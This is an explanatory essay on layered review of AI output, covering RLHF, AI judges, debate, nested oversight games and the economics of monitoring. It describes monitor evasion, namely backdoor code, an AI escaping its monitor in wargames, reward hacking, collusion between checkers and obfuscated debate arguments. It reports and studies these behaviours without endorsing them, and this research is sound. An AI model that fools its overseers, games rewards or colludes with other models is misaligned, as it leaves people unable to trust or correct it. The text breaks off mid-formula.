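# Recursive oversight: checking the people and AI systems that check AI, and where the checking stops

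## What a review chain is and what each layer checks

Recursive oversight is the review of AI behaviour in layers. A person or an AI system checks a model's work, another person or system checks that check, and so on up to a layer that people rely on without checking it further. This sequence is called a review chain, and its last layer is its end point. A checker is any person or AI system in the chain that gives a verdict on a piece of work. AI developers build review chains to train models, monitor them and support claims about their safety.

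A chatbot's answer to a single question can pass through several layers of review. A user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet, and the model writes an answer. An AI judge, which is a language model that grades or flags another model's output, scores the answer four out of five. A human rater confirms or changes the grade. A senior reviewer redoes one in fifty of the rater's decisions. A team inside the company reviews how the process runs, and an outside evaluator reviews the team.

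| Layer | What it checks | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | The work: the answer itself | The question, the answer and the grading instructions |
| Human rater | A verdict: the judge's grade | The question, the answer, the grade and the judge's stated reasons |
| Senior reviewer | A checker: the rater, through a sample of verdicts | The sampled cases and the rating guideline, and nothing of the other cases |
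| Internal team | The checkers below it and the rules they work under | Guidelines, agreement rates and error logs, but few single answers |
| Outside evaluator | The internal team | Whatever the company hands over: documents, interviews, perhaps access to the model |

Only the AI judge's task is to check the answer itself, so its grade is a first-order check. Every layer above it performs a second-order check, which examines a checker or its verdict. In practice, one job can include both. A rater who forms her own view of the ibuprofen answer before looking at the grade makes a new first-order check and then compares the two results. A rater who reads the judge's explanation, finds it sensible and clicks "confirm" learns only that the explanation is coherent, but the record looks the same as if she had checked the answer herself.

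Each layer also sees different evidence. Suppose the answer leaves out a risk to the kidneys, and neither the judge nor the rater notices. The senior reviewer can catch the omission only if the case is sampled and the reviewer knows or looks up more than the rater did. The internal team sees that the judge and rater agree, which looks like a good result on a chart of agreement rates. The outside evaluator may never see an answer about medicines.

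### How ratings train a model, and how AI judges took over much of the rating

The lowest layers of the chain developed from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first stage of training, a language model only continues the text it is given. If that text is a question about the capital of France, the model may produce more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, instead of answering (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF uses people's judgements to train the model to answer.

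*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The company used a screening test to choose 40 contractors. They first wrote good answers to prompts (the requests that users type), and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers from a set of about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

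A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer puts out a single number, a score for the answer. In the standard version, which Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, the scores s of two answers A and B give the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score shows how an answer compares with others, according to the preferences of the people who ranked them, and not whether it is good in itself. Ouyang and colleagues said these preferences were mostly their labellers' and their own. Contractors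 who had supplied no training data preferred the new model's answers at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the preferences were not peculiar to the original raters.

The reward model is therefore a checker that stands in for people, and the substitution can fail. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new player against it. The player's score from the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The researchers could see the failure because the game's own score supplied the ground truth (the correct answer, known independently of the checker), but the ibuprofen answer has no such score.

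AI judges next took the place of human raters because they cost less. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early RLHF paper on Atari games and simulated robots, estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. That is about one label every four seconds, which is too fast for anyone judging pages of medical advice. For language models in 2026, Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent.

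Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harms. People wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. A language model then read a prompt, two candidate answers and a principle, and picked the answer that better fitted the principle. These picks replaced human rankings. The developers wanted to scale up supervision and to be able to change the objective without collecting new human labels each time. In a later variant, language models write the criteria as well, with a separate list for each prompt, and grade answers against them.

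People still do some of the rating, and some developers send them the difficult cases while leaving the bulk to AI. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. Noise tends to cancel out over many ratings but bias does not, so a check on an AI judge has to look for patterns across many verdicts. One known pattern is that language models favour their own answers over other models' answers.

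A tester can also check a checker directly, using cases whose answers are already known. RewardBench was the first collection of such cases for reward models. For work that has no answer key, Leike recommended planting errors in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The tester puts a subtle flaw into a real response, shows an evaluator either the original or the flawed version, and sees whether the evaluator finds the flaw. This test is only as good as the planted flaws are similar to natural ones. An audience member objected that an evaluator might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike conceded the point.

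### Why chains form, and why they have no natural top

The more ordinary reason for a chain is volume. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that it is also the central one. A person could usually understand any one of an AI system's actions after enough study, but the system takes far too many to study them all. When a coding agent submits a change to a large program, a reviewer may need to read parts of the program, the agent's tests and the log of its steps to rule out a deliberately planted weakness. Whoever runs the project has to limit the human time spent on each action, and the tighter the limit, the more obvious a flaw can be before reviewers miss it. Delay also matters, since an agent may sit idle until the review is finished. AI judges and spot checks both let the same amount of human time cover more actions.

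Other work is too hard for people to judge even in small amounts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Leike and colleagues add machine code, folded proteins and changes to an ecosystem whose effects show only years later. Giving the same reviewer more time may not help. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods give the reviewer an AI assistant.

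Such help depends on Leike and colleagues' assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, buying a good phone is easier than building one, and confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. But they note that a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard to judge as the question is to answer, because it gives the judge no reasoning to check. They therefore ask for an explanation along with the answer.

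Any new checker can be wrong too, so the reason for adding it is also a reason for adding another. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the Nobel lecture by the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), compares two classical positions on this problem. The Roman poet Juvenal held that posting guards solves nothing, because the guards cannot be trusted either. Plato thought it absurd that the guardians of a city should need oversight.

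*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the regress for AI systems. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so a second system points it out. The second system may be wrong about the flaw in a way the person cannot see, and so may any objection to its claim. Leike's talk gives an example from programming. An assistant may have to write a complicated test to prove that a bug exists, and the test can contain bugs, so another assistant has to inspect it. Leike described knowing when to trust the assistant as an open problem at the core of the approach.

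Every real review chain stops somewhere, and how far its verdict can be trusted depends on why it stops. It may end at a question so simple that the last checker can hardly get it wrong. For example, a novice who could never assess a Go champion's moves can still count the points at the end of the game. It may also end at a person or institution that others have independent grounds to trust. Often the chain stops because money or time runs out, which gives no reason to believe the verdict.

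Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind turned this layered structure into training methods in three 2018 papers. In debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in short alternating statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and the paper supports it with formal results and a small experiment on images of digits. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model then trains on the combined answers, and the cycle repeats. They tried the method on five toy problems with a hand-written program in place of the person, so they didn't test whether people can split up real questions this way. In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues,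 an agent trained on a simpler task helps a person evaluate the next, more capable agent. They compared this to a company in which each manager judges only the staff directly below, and they left open whether small errors at one level grow into larger ones at the next. The label "recursive oversight" comes from *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems by a team at Anthropic, which applies it to debate and task splitting. The general recipe in that list is to start with an imperfect training signal, such as the approval of human evaluators, use AI assistants trained on that signal to construct a better one, and repeat.

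In all three proposals, AI systems help a person judge, and the person's judgement is the end point. The company's ibuprofen chain instead has further checkers above the human rater, because raters make mistakes too.

### Correct output, rule-abiding conduct, aligned model

Approval at the top of a review chain can mean different things. For example, a coding agent might be told to fix a program until it passes its tests, without changing the tests.

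A chain may have to establish that the output is correct, which here means that the program works. The evidence is in the program and in the world, and sometimes there is ground truth to compare the output with. Human approval is a weaker substitute. Raters clearly preferred the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained to the original GPT-3, but on tasks such as summarising a given text, it still made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

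A chain may instead have to check whether an agent followed a rule. An agent can break the rule about the tests and still deliver a working program, or obey every instruction and deliver a broken one. The finished program may not show whether the agent followed the rule, so the checker needs the log of the agent's steps and a rule clear enough to apply. Even a single AI judge moves between these tasks. Lambert gives two sample questions from a constitution, whether an answer is truthful and whether it encourages violence. Judging truthfulness requires knowledge of the subject, while judging encouragement of violence requires a careful reading and some agreement on what counts as encouragement.

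Alignment is the hardest thing to establish. A model is aligned if its goals and dispositions match what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. For the coding agent, this includes whether it would have left the tests alone if nobody had kept a log, which neither the program nor the log can show. Anthropic conceded in its list that its measurements of alignment focused on fairly superficial properties, such as whether a model is pleasant and refuses harmful requests, and it wanted evidence that models behave well "for the right reason". It gave the example of a student who is cleverer than the teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks, even though the student knows they are wrong. A second-order check of the grades against the teacher's marking scheme could find no errors.

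The lower layers of the ibuprofen chain check for correctness and compliance with rules. The internal team and the outside evaluator usually handle questions about alignment, and much of their evidence consists of the lower layers' verdicts on outputs and conduct.

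## Theory: does adding layers of review make the result more reliable?

Suppose a checker catches 80% of the faults in a batch of work, and a second checker of the same quality reviews the same batch. If the second is no more likely than usual to miss the faults that the first missed, it catches 80% of those as well. Together they miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%, and catch 96%. A third independent checker raises the share caught to 99.2%. If the checkers are fully independent, adding enough of them can achieve any level of reliability short of 100%, even if each one is mediocre.

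Two checkers have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose half of what each checker misses is invisible to both, perhaps because neither has read about the kidney risk that the ibuprofen answer left out. This shared blind spot covers 10% of all faults. Of the other 90%, each checker misses one fault in nine, so both miss one in 81, or about 1.1% of all faults. The pair catches about 89% instead of 96%, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't raise that above 90%. A less accurate checker with different blind spots would catch more of the remaining faults than another copy of the existing ones.

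AI checkers may well make correlated errors. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that supervising models resemble the models they watch, can inherit their biases and may fail together with them. It therefore calls for more varied sources of evidence as well as more hierarchy. Experiments can measure how much AI judges' errors overlap in practice. A chain of review can also create correlated errors, for example if a rater sees the AI judge's grade before she reads the answer.

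False alarms add up too. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of acceptable work and a single flag is enough to reject it, two independent checkers reject almost 10% of acceptable work and five reject 23%. Requiring two checkers to agree before rejecting anything nearly eliminates false alarms, but if each catches 80% of faults independently, they then reject only 64% of faulty work. The usual compromise is to send disagreements to another checker, which adds another layer.

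In these examples, one alert checker is enough to catch a fault, but other chains work only if every stage succeeds. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) considers chains of small language models, each building on the previous one's output. If each of L stages fails with probability ε, the whole chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^L. A chain of ten stages, each with a 5% error rate, fails about 40% of the time. The paper's remedy, drawn from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, is to insert error-correcting stages at regular intervals. This can keep the overall error rate bounded however long the chain is, as long as a correcting stage is wrong less often than the work it receives.

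### Weak models overseeing stronger ones

In recursive reward modelling and related methods, people trust a weak model to oversee a somewhat stronger one, then trust the stronger one to oversee the next, and every stage has to succeed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess uses. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, then:

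P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard that trails by 400 points wins one game in eleven, or 9.1%.

A model gets two ratings in each game, one for playing Guard and one for playing Houdini. The researchers compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off once the model plays perfectly. They saw all three phases in a simple counting game. The important number for oversight is the slope of the rising part. A slope of 2 means that each extra point of general ability adds two points to the model's rating in the game.

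They then had language models play four games meant to resemble real oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers, who are the Guards, try to identify and vote out one hidden killer before it eliminates too many of them.
- In debate, Houdinis play both debaters over three rounds, and the Guard plays the judge, without access to the source text.
- In backdoor code, the Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one input that the Houdini has chosen. The Guard inspects the code.
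- In wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped.

The researchers used the fitted slopes to calculate how often the best possible chain would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 Arena points above the first Guard.

| Game | How skill changed with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
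|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Both improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, Houdinis barely did | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far above the other results but close to no oversight at all, because a judge who picks a side at random already wins half the time. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to spot. A shorter account, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that success falls to roughly zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

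#### Why more steps can help or hurt

A chain with more steps asks less of each Guard, because each Houdini is only slightly stronger than the model watching it. But every step is another chance to fail, and the chain succeeds only if all of them do. Engels and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of success at each step. When both slopes equal 1, a chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability:

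P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

G, the general gap, is the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. D, the domain gap, is the Houdini's lead over that Guard in the game itself.

With a general gap of 400 and a domain gap of 0, the final Houdini is much more capable overall, but the game favours Guards enough to make the two evenly matched, so one step succeeds half the time. With two steps, each Guard has a 200-point lead and wins 76% of the time, so both Guards win 57.7% of the time. With three steps, each Guard wins 82% of the time, but all three win slightly less often than both do with two steps.

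If the domain gap rises to 400, neither side has an advantage when Guard and Houdini have equal general ability. Each Guard is then weaker than its opponent no matter how many steps the chain has, and every extra step lowers the total.

| Steps | Domain gap 0 | Domain gap 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.7% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best whenever the two gaps are equal, as in the second case. When the game overwhelmingly favours Guards, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, which is about two for a gap of 400 and nine for a gap of 1,500. In this model, extra layers help only when an overseer has the advantage over an equally able system trying to evade it. That advantage can shrink as systems become more capable. In the coding game, Guards started with an advantage, but Houdinis gained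 more from each increase in general ability.

These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that the steps are independent, which justifies multiplying their probabilities. The researchers ran only single steps and note that links between steps could make errors better or worse. Correlation undermines a pair of redundant checkers, but it can help a chain in which every step must succeed. If two steps that each succeed 76% of the time always succeed and fail together, the chain succeeds 76% of the time, compared with 57.7% if they are independent.

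The model also assumes that once a Guard wins, the Houdini it oversaw becomes a loyal Guard and uses all its ability to watch the next Houdini. A real AI system could pass a check and remain only partly aligned. The researchers could also see who had won each game, whereas the operators of a real chain would have only the Guard's report.

The last assumption is that Chatbot Arena scores measure ability. They record which answers people like, and Engels and colleagues concede that this may explain some of the misfit among weaker models. The scores of the models they used ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so the success rates at a gap of 400 are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The comparison between one step and several is more useful than any single percentage.

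### Checkers who respond to incentives

So far each checker has had a fixed level of skill. But people adjust their effort to what others are doing, so adding a layer can change how hard the existing checkers work.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US nuclear plants hurried to add guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could reduce security. One of his reasons was that guards may relax when they know others are on watch. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective, and six are 0% effective.

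*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) replied that no public data supported these numbers and that the collapse depends on assuming each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by a fixed amount. If each new guard instead lowers it by 15% of its current value, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn found this more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and evidently do not find them useless. With more guards, a facility can also require two people to be present for any critical task. Bunn wanted data from mock attacks to settle the question. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons why extra guards can backfire.

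The danger is greater when the later check covers only a sample. Suppose the rater of ibuprofen answers catches 80% of faults when she works alone, but 78% when she knows that a senior reviewer will check after her. He redoes one case in fifty. Even if he never makes a mistake, he recovers only about 0.4 percentage points of what she misses, so together they catch about 78.4% of faults, fewer than she caught alone. Sampling helps if the prospect of a spot check makes her more careful, or if what the reviewer finds changes how she works. Experiments are again needed to find out how people behave when someone double-checks them.

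#### Collusion

A supervisor may also side with the person they supervise. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes an owner who cannot judge the quality of a worker's parts and hires an engineer to sample them. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, a fixed salary keeps the engineer honest, since lying earns nothing, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports. But if the two can exchange favours in secret, the worker can share the reward for a good report with the engineer. In the extreme case where the owner observes only delivery, the engineer's reports become worthless, whatever the salary. As evidence that this happens, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state enterprises usually sided with their workers. The theory explains why organisations rotate supervisors and bind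 them with impersonal rules.

Secrecy can work against the colluders as well. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes a scheme in which an employer varies a monitor's wage at random and tells only the monitor what it is. A monitor who takes a bribe risks losing that wage, so a well-paid monitor wants a larger bribe, and the criminal does not know how much to offer. A low offer may lead to prosecution, and a high one may cost more than the crime is worth. In a simple version of the model, random wages cut the cost of deterring crime by more than half under plausible assumptions. They can backfire if monitors already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes, because the criminal then faces uncertainty anyway. It is unclear what could replace the secret wage between two AI systems, especially two copies of the same model, which are likely to reason alike.

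#### Ending the regress

Hurwicz pointed out that having each guard watch several others does not end the regress, since the capacity for guarding can still run out. But he thought a chain of guards could end in several ways. Some people are honest by conviction and have the standing to discipline those below them. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, and ambitious officials may expose it to advance their careers. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, with the first guard watching the last, although this works only if being watched makes each guard honest.

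*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) gives a more specific answer, which is to secretly plant problems for the monitor to find. For example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. A bonus for finding mismatches would encourage him to invent them, and a flat wage would let him skip the counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none.

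The payments have to make guessing unattractive. Say Ann takes money one night in ten. Following Rahman's formula, she pays Bob 10 units for a correct report on those nights and 1.11 units on the others. He earns an average of 1 unit a night whether he always reports a mismatch or never does. If he counts the till, he averages 2, and the extra unit compensates him for the effort. Ann can check his report without counting the till herself, because she knows whether she took money. Airport security staff are tested the same way when their managers add images of bombs to the X-ray screen.

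With this scheme, a review chain can end with someone who plants faults and knows where they are, and who needs no further checker of the same kind. Rahman admits that the scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor about the planted faults. It also tests only whether the monitor notices faults that someone has thought to plant.

#### Vigilance when errors are rare

Planted faults matter more as AI improves. The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that keeping a human reviewer alert becomes more expensive as the AI makes fewer mistakes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result. A reviewer can accept the AI's output without looking, and her effort changes the final output only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. If her pay rises in proportion to the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to sustain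 a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

In the paper's simplest example, a reviewer chooses an effort level e from 0 to 1, which is also her chance of catching an AI error. The effort costs her e²/2. If she earns R for each correct output, she chooses e = R × p, where p is the AI's error rate. For her to make half the maximum effort, R must be 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. As long as pay depends only on accuracy, a better payment formula can slow this growth in R but cannot stop it. This also applies to paying reviewers for agreeing with each other, so adding a second reviewer does not solve the problem.

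Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by planting some wrong AI outputs, called sentinels, among the reviewer's tasks and paying her a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 10, she again chooses half of full effort, however accurate the AI is on the other tasks. She collects half of the bonuses, so they cost 0.25 per task on average. Like the flaws that Leike suggested planting, the sentinels have to resemble natural mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, suggests instead using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which work to check.

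Paying reviewers cannot make up for a lack of skill, however. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models reviewers who learn mainly by dealing with the AI's failures and who forget when they rely on it. In this model, the better the AI, the larger the share of cases reviewers must work through without it to stay competent. For radiologists, the estimated share is more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the time the AI saves.

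### Human time as the limit

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that reviewers can check everything carefully only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. If V × L exceeds C, even diligent reviewers have to skip cases or hurry through them.

Naito argues that AI output eventually overtakes the reviewers, because hiring tends to add reviewers at a steady pace while AI output can grow by a percentage each year. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones this by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They expect the human capacity to verify AI's work to replace intelligence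 as the limit on growth.

Extra layers of review compete for the same reviewers' time. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) simulates networks of AI workers and correctors. In the simulation, a shortage of corrector capacity lowered quality by 0.106, while correlated errors lowered it by only 0.008. The simulation uses the same assumptions as the theory it tests, so the comparison may not hold in a real organisation. Layering may also lead managers to overestimate an AI, because they see only its corrected work. In the simulation, such managers gave the AI 36% too much authority, and the effect grew stronger when one layer's corrected output became the next layer's input.

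One reply is to have people review fewer cases and to choose those cases better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases pile up. If an automatic filter sends her too few cases, it lets dangerous actions through without her review, and if it sends too many, she starts approving them without looking. The safest share of cases to send her is therefore below 100%. This result follows from the assumption that she tires and is not a finding about real people, but selective review has some experimental support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more problems than sending everything, with the false-positive rate held at 1%.

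Naito's argument also applies only when outsiders can submit as much as they like and no mechanical test can settle whether the work is correct. Patent offices and scientific journals meet both conditions. By contrast, a company that runs its own coding agents can limit how many it starts, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof without using a mathematician's time. If review capacity also grows by a percentage each year, at least as fast as the workload, the limit is never reached.

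AI checkers are the most likely source of such growth. Naito objects that any fallible AI checker must itself be checked, and Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots would give false confidence. Naito's objection is weaker for ordinary errors, because people can estimate how often an AI checker fails without repeating all of its work. A random sample of a few hundred verdicts gives a usable estimate whether the checker has passed ten thousand outputs or ten million, as long as the people can recognise faults.

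Rare, serious faults are much harder to rule out this way. If people examine 300 approved actions at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. A million approved actions could still contain nearly 10,000 faults. They would have to examine about three million actions and find no faults to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

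## Theory: how much human judgement a check needs

Random sampling rarely finds a single serious fault among a million steps. But if an AI system knows where the fault is and gains by pointing it out, a person only has to check that step. Debate relies on this. Theorists have worked out which questions a weak judge could settle with such help and how much of the argument the judge would have to read.

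Suppose an AI system, the defender, states the closing balance of an account after 1,048,576 transactions. The judge can add two numbers but has no time to read the ledger. A second system, the challenger, says the balance is wrong. The debate then runs as follows:

1. The defender states the balance halfway through the ledger.
2. The challenger picks the half that contains an error. If the halfway balance is wrong, there is an error in the first half. If it is right, the error must be in the second.
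3. The defender states the balance halfway through the disputed half, and the challenger picks again.
4. After 20 rounds a single transaction is left. The defender has already stated the balances before and after it, so the judge does one addition and sees who is right.

Correct additions cannot produce a wrong total, so if the closing balance is wrong, a challenger that can redo the sums will always find a faulty addition. If the defender has been accurate throughout, every addition the challenger could pick is correct. Checking the one addition the challenger picks is therefore enough to judge the whole ledger.

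*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same narrowing might work in code review. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a given input. The first debater traces the function step by step, and its opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A human judge can look up the installed version without understanding the rest of the change.

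This works only if a specific objection is easier to judge than a whole piece of work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research-level mathematics, with a fairly weak language model as the judge. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging whether one alleged error was real and fatal.

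### What ideal debaters could settle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in 2018 that, with optimal play, debate can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. The time the computer takes can grow far faster. A memory of only 300 bits has about 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a program may pass through a large part of them before it finishes. The judge of a debate needs only time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size.

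Board games show why this is possible. A written proof that White can force a win must include a winning answer to every possible reply by Black, through to the end of the game. The number of lines in such a proof grows exponentially with the length of the game. Two perfect players need to play only one of those lines. If White can force a win, White will win that game, and the judge only has to look at the final position. Every problem in PSPACE can be turned into a game of this kind. If a single AI system gave the same judge a written proof instead, the judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. These problems form the class NP, which most complexity theorists think is much smaller than PSPACE.

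The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the ledger example, a challenger that can't work out the correct halfway balance doesn't know which half to pick.

### Errors that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics questions in which people played both the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and implies the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false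 assumptions to prove anything.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with two prime factors that nobody is known to have found. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that it has factors. The dishonest debater says that it has none and splits this claim in two: there is no prime factor below some number X, and none above it. At least one half is false. If the honest debater could always tell which half was false, it could keep splitting until it reached a factor. Ordinary computers have no known fast way to find one, so the honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere.

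The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument. In both cases, the judge sees one debater vouch for a long argument and the other insist that it contains an error without being able to say where. Checking steps at random is unlikely to show which debater is right, because almost every step is correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In one they mapped, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

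They had earlier extended the PSPACE result to a larger class of problems by letting a debater question a saved copy of its opponent that did not know how the debate had continued. That result also assumed unlimited computing power. They now concluded that when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust essentially only what the debaters have the resources to verify. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Similarly, a capable model may have sound intuitions that do not help it find the flaw in an argument built from simpler concepts.

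### Making the honest debater's task feasible

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computing power. The debater has to write out the complete argument at the start, in steps that a person could judge, so the debate no longer narrows gradually. For the ledger, the debater would write out more than a million running balances. An opponent with similar computing power can then check every step and point to a false one. The RSA trick fails because the dishonest debater would have to write out a search for factors that it could never finish.

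The drawback is the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that an AI coding system would have to document how and why every piece of its program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Their method, prover-estimator debate, again narrows the dispute to a small part of the argument, but doesn't require anyone to find the flaw.

One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's previous probability with its new ones, or with a human judgement in the last round. The prover gains in proportion to the difference if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one. It also earns an initial reward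 if the estimator's opening probability favours the prover's answer.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim almost no chance. These figures are consistent because the estimator expects exactly one of the ten to be false. The prover has to find a wrong probability. Whichever subclaim it picks is probably true, so the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by at most one point. The prover gains almost nothing, and it doesn't get the initial reward for its original claim.

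The researchers proved that, for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's average gains low without using much more computing power than the prover. How much more depends heavily on q, the number of subclaims in each round, because the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover needs more than a true claim. It must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, stability requires that

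P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

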